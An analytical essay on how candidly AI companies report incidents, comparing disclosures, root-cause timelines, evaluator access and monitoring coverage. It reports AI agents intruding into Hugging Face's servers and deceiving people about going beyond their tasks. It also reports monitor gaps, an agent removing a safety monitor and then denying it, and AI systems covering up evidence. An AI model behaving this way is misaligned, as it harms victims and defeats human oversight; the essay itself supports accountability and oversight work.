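Most AI companies disclose more about the cause of an incident than the typical American breach notice does. About two-thirds of the notices that the Identity Theft Resource Center counted omitted the cause of the attack. Of the 19 AI cases with a company statement, about four lacked a real explanation of how someone got in. However, the AI cases are prominent incidents at technical companies, while the Center's figures cover thousands of ordinary organisations.

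Security reports such as Cloudflare's on its 2023 intrusion are more useful to other defenders because they include indicators of compromise, which Hugging Face's timeline and Anthropic's espionage report left out. Jessica Hebenstreit, a security practitioner quoted by IANS, complained that OpenAI told defenders to learn from its incident without describing what they could do. Hugging Face was more practical, advising defenders to have an AI model ready for investigations before an attack.

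### Root cause

Companies name technical faults sooner than they name their own decisions. The three most detailed accounts from summer 2026 all followed this order.

| Incident | Technical cause published first | Company's own failing published later | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face: July intrusion | Flaws in software that processes uploads | An over-powerful credential, and an alert that did not page staff | 11 |
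| OpenAI: intrusion into Hugging Face | An unknown flaw in outside software | Staff let the test continue after a warning | 36 |
| Anthropic: first three intrusions | Test machines connected to the internet | A training choice that favoured a more usable model | 41 |

An innocent explanation is that engineers can find a software flaw by reading logs, whereas working out why someone made a decision takes interviews and may involve several departments. But a company can publish both the flaw and the reasons for the decision quickly if it wants to, as TanStack did on the day of its attack and OpenAI did two days later.

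OpenAI and Anthropic both eventually identified their own training as part of the cause. These admissions went further than anything in the security companies' reports, which mostly describe failures an outside expert could have guessed.

The reports omit some decisions, such as OpenAI's choice to send people's names to Mixpanel, or whatever Meta and Google failed to check in Irregular's tests. Anthropic cited "a blameless postmortem culture" in its July report. That is a good reason to leave out employees' names, but not to leave the misunderstanding with Irregular unexplained.

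Unlike Okta, none of the AI companies mainly blamed one employee's mistake, although xAI came close by blaming an unauthorised change. The best AI reports are as frank about management as Cloudflare's report on its 2023 intrusion.

### Scope

The stated scope grew in six of the 20 cases. In five of them, the company reported the larger scope in a fuller account published later. In the sixth, the Mixpanel breach, OpenAI corrected its notice to include some ChatGPT users.

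Most of the other companies never updated their first account, so those accounts may be just as incomplete. The table therefore supports only the conclusion that when AI companies kept investigating and published the results, they generally found more damage. Some smaller corrections lowered earlier figures. Anthropic reduced its figure for how fast the espionage campaign had run, and later shortened its estimate of how long a malicious package had been available.

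Three of the six first accounts warned readers to expect changes: both companies' notices on the Hugging Face intrusion, and Anthropic's report on its first three intrusions. OpenAI's first accounts of the ChatGPT bug and the Mixpanel breach, and Anthropic's first account of the three bugs in Claude, reassured people too soon.

Okta and LastPass made the same mistake. Overall, AI companies do not do clearly better or worse on this test than established security companies.

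Full reports also include more precise counts than first notices. Axios noted OpenAI's finding that its agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, a number missing from OpenAI's first notice. Even the full report omitted the total number of servers Hugging Face had, so readers could not tell what share the agents had reached. Cloudflare gave totals throughout its 2023 account, which no AI company has yet matched.

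### Limits of the comparison

Twenty cases are too few for precise conclusions, and OpenAI and Anthropic account for 14 of them, so a pattern in the table may reflect the habits of those two companies. After both companies disclosed intrusions by their models in July, Lowenstein Sandler warned that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. Meta and Google have since provided two more cases, but with so little detail that they mainly add to the evidence about nondisclosure.

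The cases also differ in ways that affect every column. Users alert a company to a broken chatbot within hours, while a model's intrusion can go unnoticed in old test records for months. Incidents that look alike may also differ. ComplexDiscovery objected to treating the intrusions of summer 2026 as one escape repeated several times, because the controls had failed in different ways. The security companies are also a small group, chosen because their reports were unusually good or instructively bad.

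Missing incidents are probably a bigger problem. The table leaves out a separate incident in Irregular's tests, which OpenAI disclosed on 4 August, because few details are available. According to The Decoder, METR had documented dozens more cases of misbehaving agents across all the major AI companies. Many of these may have been minor, but they suggest the published cases are a small selection.

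Companies did much of that selection themselves. According to Arnold and Llerena, the state laws on AI incidents arguably did not require OpenAI to report even the Hugging Face intrusion. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident in those laws require actual harm, and the fourth requires a model to deceive its developer in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena also warned that companies that volunteer information would face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones.

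UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026) described how Congress responded to OpenAI's disclosure within two days. Two members cited the incident in support of a bill they introduced that would require developers to be able to shut down powerful systems. Two others introduced a bill that would require incident reporting and independent audits. Both may be good ideas, but the prospect of such a response could discourage companies from disclosing incidents, so the table is likely to include more failings of open companies than of secretive ones.

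Comparisons based on first notices also go out of date. Lowenstein Sandler counted roughly a week between the agents' escape and OpenAI's discovery that they were responsible. OpenAI later dated the escape to 8 July, 12 days before it identified its agents. The firm also wrote that the affected companies had not noticed the intrusions themselves, but Hugging Face had noticed its own. The firm warned that both companies' accounts were largely self-reported and might change, and both changed within six weeks.

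Changes of this kind can be a sign of honesty, since a company that publishes one notice with few details and never updates it will show no such changes. Judged only on the last two columns, Hugging Face looks worse in July 2026, when it explained almost everything, than in May 2024, when it never explained how the intruder got in.

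## What the record implies for trusting future reports

The number of incidents a company reports can mislead readers, because it depends on both how many the company had and how many it chose to publish. A report on an incident that outsiders would have found anyway also shows little about a company's openness, since a secretive company would have had to report it too.

### Two companies with ten incidents each

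Suppose two invented companies, Birch and Cedar, each have ten incidents in a year. Users, victims or journalists would find four of them at each company without the company's help. Birch reports only those four, while Cedar reports those four and four more that nobody outside the company would have noticed.

| | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 10 | 10 |
| Incidents outsiders would find anyway | 4 | 4 |
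| Incidents reported | 4 | 8 |
| Reported incidents that outsiders would have missed | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Incidents still secret | 6 | 2 |

Judging each report by whether the incident would have come out without the company's help is better than counting reports. Cedar made twice as many reports as Birch, but it did not necessarily have twice as many problems.

Suppose a reader initially thinks a company is equally likely to be open or secretive. An open company reports two-thirds of the incidents that outsiders would miss, and a secretive one reports a tenth. Both report every incident that outsiders would find, so a report of one of those leaves the chance that the company is open at 50%. If both kinds of company have the same number of incidents that outsiders would miss, a report of one is almost seven times as likely to come from an open company and raises the chance to 87%.

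Even so, an open company of this kind keeps one incident secret for every two it volunteers. A company that volunteers no incidents may have had none to disclose, so readers cannot distinguish Birch from a company that had only four incidents.

Companies were the first to reveal eight of the 20 incidents, but they could hardly have hidden some of these. OpenAI needed Mac users to update their applications after the Axios and TanStack attacks, and Hugging Face had to revoke users' tokens in 2024. Anthropic's July report on its models' first three intrusions is better evidence of openness, because the two victims the company had reached had not noticed the intrusions. Its September report on the fourth intrusion is weaker evidence, because staff found that case while gathering records for METR, which might well have found it too.

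The same reasoning applies to details. OpenAI could not have hidden its part in the Hugging Face intrusion for long, but it could probably have kept quiet about its staff's decision to let the test continue after an alert. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reasoned similarly about a 186-page document that Anthropic published in August 2026. He found some of its contents alarming but was slightly reassured, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected Anthropic to admit them all. He added the condition "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

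### Confessing after a rival

Anthropic published its July report nine days after OpenAI's first notice, which weakens the evidence somewhat. Once one company has admitted that its models broke into another organisation, the next admission is less shocking and may compare well with the first.

*Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements* (Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer, 2011) uses a mathematical model to study this effect in financial news. Investors in the model can't tell whether a silent firm has any news, so a firm with bad news can delay announcing it. When bad news about the wider market arrives, investors think less of the silent firms as well. Some of those firms then gain by announcing their own bad news immediately, because it is better than what investors now fear. Acharya notes in his summary of the paper that profit warnings cluster within industries, whereas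 good news does not.

Anthropic's report fits the model, since Anthropic's incidents were smaller than OpenAI's and the report listed the differences. But Meta and Google could have taken the same opportunity, and both waited until journalists had the story. Anthropic's disclosure is therefore still some evidence of its candor, though weaker than if it had disclosed first.

In a study of ordinary cyberattacks, *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, Amir, Levi and Livne (2018) found that managers tended to disclose the milder attacks and withhold the more severe ones. They compared attacks that firms had disclosed voluntarily with attacks that firms had withheld and outsiders later discovered. Share prices fell by about 3.6% in the month when outsiders discovered a withheld attack, but by only 0.7% for disclosed attacks. Investors' anger at the concealment may explain some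 of that gap, so it probably exaggerates how much worse the withheld attacks were.

If AI companies behave like the firms in that study, their unpublished incidents are on average worse than their published ones. That assumption is very uncertain, because the study covered attacks by outsiders on publicly traded firms, not models that misbehave during tests.

### Legal pressure after disclosure

After the summer's reports, officials issued subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for evidence, in addition to the letters from Congress. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in the week of its full report on the Hugging Face intrusion. According to Axios, other state attorneys general had also asked the company to preserve internal documents. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed both OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News reported that the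 FTC was looking into possible consumer protection violations and had sought documents on safety incidents.

These were again the two companies that had published the most about their models' intrusions, although the FTC may have chosen them for other reasons.

A company that thought only about money would compare the cost of reporting an incident with the cost of being caught hiding it, multiplied by the chance of being caught. If that chance is 10%, hiding is cheaper unless exposure would cost more than ten times as much as a voluntary report. The share prices in Amir and colleagues' study suggest that exposure costs about five times as much. Taken at face value, that would make reporting worthwhile only when the chance of discovery was above about 20%. Every subpoena that follows a voluntary report makes reporting less worthwhile, and in the invented example Cedar would face twice as many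 inquiries as Birch for the same number of incidents.

This argument is right about the incentive, but officials were investigating an intrusion into another company and could hardly overlook it just because OpenAI had admitted it. Subpoenas also make hidden facts more likely to come out, so a company that expects investigators to read its internal messages gains less by leaving out an embarrassing decision. This may have encouraged OpenAI to disclose what happened on 27 June, although it must have drafted most of its report before Alabama's subpoena arrived.

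Others reply that the public should not have to depend on voluntary candour. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators of the OpenAI incident, told Axios in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* that the industry needs rules "enforced uniformly and fairly". She was talking about safety standards in general, but the point applies to reporting too. If every company had to report, the first to do so would no longer stand out. Amir and colleagues likewise suggested that regulators consider tighter disclosure requirements. Google's silence supports the case for such requirements, since Google had two rivals' examples to follow and still judged that it did not need to say anything.

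A duty to report would work better if it also protected those who comply. One model is US aviation, where pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation through a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. Ezell and colleagues point out that the formal systems in aviation, health care and heavy industry collect near-misses as well as accidents, which lets investigators look for patterns across many cases. The takeover of OpenAI's Artifactory server, which staff discovered on 5 July, was a near-miss. A confidential report to other laboratories that week could have warned them without risking a subpoena. This protection should not extend to victims' claims for compensation, or companies could escape responsibility for serious damage by reporting it.

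Anonymity is a cheaper form of protection, and METR has already offered it to companies.

### METR's 44 incidents and its call for investigations

In May 2026 METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a study of the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a good deal of private information. According to the report, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public information it could disclose.

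METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue that accompanies the study, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR observed 18 of them in its own tests, found 24 in public documents, and received two anonymously from companies taking part in the study. In 25 of the 44, the agent went beyond its task and tried to deceive someone about it.

Anthropic's own system cards supplied 21 of the 24 public cases, and an OpenAI blog post supplied the other three. The gap more likely arises because Anthropic publishes more of what it finds, as Cedar does, than because its models misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's. None of the cases came from Google or Meta, but that doesn't mean their models never misbehave. METR searched only for incidents described in enough detail, and it warned that it could not rule out much more severe ones that companies had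 not reported or had not caught.

The two anonymous cases are too few to show whether anonymity helps. The companies may have had little else to share, or may not have trusted the promise of anonymity.

A week after OpenAI's first notice about Hugging Face, METR proposed something more demanding. According to The Decoder, it wanted AI companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation in depth. The researchers would need to:

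- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour
- read complete transcripts, or use the original test environments
- interview staff
- search the training data for similar behaviour and count how often it occurred

For the most thorough investigations, METR suggested removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. It also wanted investigators to judge whether the company's planned fixes would address the causes. The August inquiry at OpenAI was much narrower.

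### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access. Among other duties, they would check the company's safety commitments and "report incidents", as quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). Evaluators already working inside a company could learn of an incident when staff do, which would make it much harder for the company to hide it.

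Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had started. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it wanted evaluators to see that material and publish their evidence and conclusions. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their findings. Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

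Sam Altman made a similar promise in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company. All four can publish, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with company equipment, workspace and internal tools | No veto, but Anthropic can require some redactions |
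| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | Two reports. Apollo can explain how redactions affected its conclusions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Some findings, though the main readers are OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR at OpenAI | Models and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Subject to redactions and delays |
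| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a few models, their written reasoning and OpenAI's alignment tests | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

METR's work at OpenAI concerns reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed, so its assignment is the most likely of the four to uncover unreported incidents.

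Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff will study at least one internal-only model but cannot publish results about it. This restriction matters because an unreleased research model led the intrusion into Hugging Face. If Transluce found similar behaviour in an internal-only model, it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full findings, but it could not tell the public. However, Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will publish which requests for access OpenAI refused.

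Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) thought the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, noted that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the programme because nobody had forced OpenAI to create it, but agreed that it did not meet the promise.

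Von Arx's complaint is especially relevant to incident reports. An evaluator can learn what an agent did from its transcript, but would need interviews and internal messages to learn why staff who saw the warnings did not stop the test, which was the biggest gap in OpenAI's August report. Apollo Research can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so, so readers at least know where to look.

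Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued in September that tests of finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident because the problem arose much earlier in development. It called for evaluators to have the same access employees have. Apollo hoped to do this work itself, but the argument is sound, since the model that led the attack was never meant for release. In November, Apollo accepted narrower terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its right to explain its limits publicly as an essential part of the deal.

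Gyges doubts that METR can hold even Anthropic to account. He argues that METR has too few staff, that its people have close social ties to those they are checking, and that Anthropic can revoke all of METR's authority. METR has disclosed the ties, and it shares a research centre with some AI companies' employees. The staffing problem may ease, because METR's *Updates* page lists about $71 million in funding commitments over the six months to August 2026. The lack of guaranteed access is more serious, because Anthropic might accept the embarrassment of throwing METR out if the alternative was a damaging report.

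Redactions are a more immediate problem. Anthropic, for example, cut parts of METR's November report on AI-assisted research. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and wrote that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore had to trust METR's judgement on points where experts might disagree.

About six weeks earlier, Cotra (2026) had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that readers must trust investigators not to lie, but should otherwise see enough evidence to form their own views. She added that publishing the evidence lets outsiders tell rigorous evaluators from friendly ones, which matters when companies choose their own evaluators. She conceded that redactions and limited time make full openness impossible, and that her team's report on the OpenAI incident had left out the prompts it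 used.

### Whether companies know their own incidents

Evaluators can press a company to report what it knows, but some incidents never reach anyone there who would recognise them. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research tested the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents for misbehaviour. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes their access to OpenAI's code, documents and monitoring instructions, and their interviews with about a dozen staff. They gave OpenAI a 61-page internal report.

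*Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) shows how much agent activity could have escaped notice. The evaluators estimated that between 75% and 94% of the activity of agents running on OpenAI's strongest models was eligible for monitoring. For agents using Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the figure was 99.2%. But a fault left about 10% of the eligible Codex activity unmonitored from May to July, so the share actually monitored was closer to 89%. When the test began, the system did not cover reinforcement learning runs at all.

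The researchers also found ways an agent could have avoided the monitor. They could not determine whether any agent had used one particular weakness to delay being checked. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its working safeguards, but they had not verified this. In the company's favour, its staff had found the fault behind the 10% gap before the evaluators arrived.

Rein and Kaufman tested the system as it stood on 21 July, so their findings do not contradict OpenAI's August claim that its current monitoring would have caught the Hugging Face intrusion. But they show why a company's list of known incidents may be incomplete even when the company is honest. "We know of no other cases" means little unless the company also says what share of its agents' activity it examined. Anthropic has had the same problem. According to METR's list of publications, a similar three-week test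 there, published in March 2026, also found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic later missed its fourth intrusion because its first search overlooked a set of transcripts.

Companies' records may also become less reliable as models improve. None of the agents in METR's 44 incidents had effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, but by October 2026 METR was warning that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. Constantin also mentions an OpenAI agent that removed a safety monitor and then denied it. Earlier investigations of models' intrusions relied heavily on what the models had written down, and future investigators may have less of that material.

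### What companies have promised

AI companies had made few promises about reporting incidents, so readers cannot hold most companies to one. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute looked for each company's framework for reporting serious incidents and found no information about one at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. These companies may have had internal procedures, but the public did not know what would count as a serious incident, who would hear about it or how soon.

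The institute did find narrower commitments. Anthropic had promised to tell the US government if a model needed stronger protections than those in the company's second safety level. Google DeepMind aimed to tell authorities about models that posed serious unmitigated risks. Anthropic and OpenAI regularly published reports on how criminals and spies misused their models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had also signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities and threats, though the institute could not determine how they used it. Separately, the EU's code of practice and Chinese rules require some reports to authorities, but the public may never see them.

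OpenAI told the institute that it had formal plans with "escalation thresholds and mechanisms" and staff on call. About seven months later, its on-call staff let the test continue after the alert of 27 June 2026. The plans may not have covered internal tests, but the episode shows that a company's description of its procedures is weak evidence that they work.

Amodei's promise that outside evaluators would report incidents is newer and more specific. A reader could test it by checking whether METR or Anthropic first discloses the next incident.

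### Questions for the next report

A reader who has only the company's own account can still ask:

- Would anyone outside have discovered the incident? If not, the company deserves more credit for reporting it.
- Had another company just admitted something similar? If so, the admission was easier to make.
- When did anyone at the company first see a sign of trouble, including people whose warning went nowhere?
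- How did the company look for related incidents, and what share of its records did it search? A search for one kind of failure may miss others.
- Does "no evidence" mean that staff checked complete logs, or that there were no logs to check?
- Which of the company's own decisions does it list among the causes?
- Do the victims agree with the account, and can anyone identify them to ask?
- What could outside investigators not examine, and what did the company remove from their findings?
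- Has the company said when it will publish the answers it does not yet have? If that date passes without an update, the remaining questions were probably the awkward ones.
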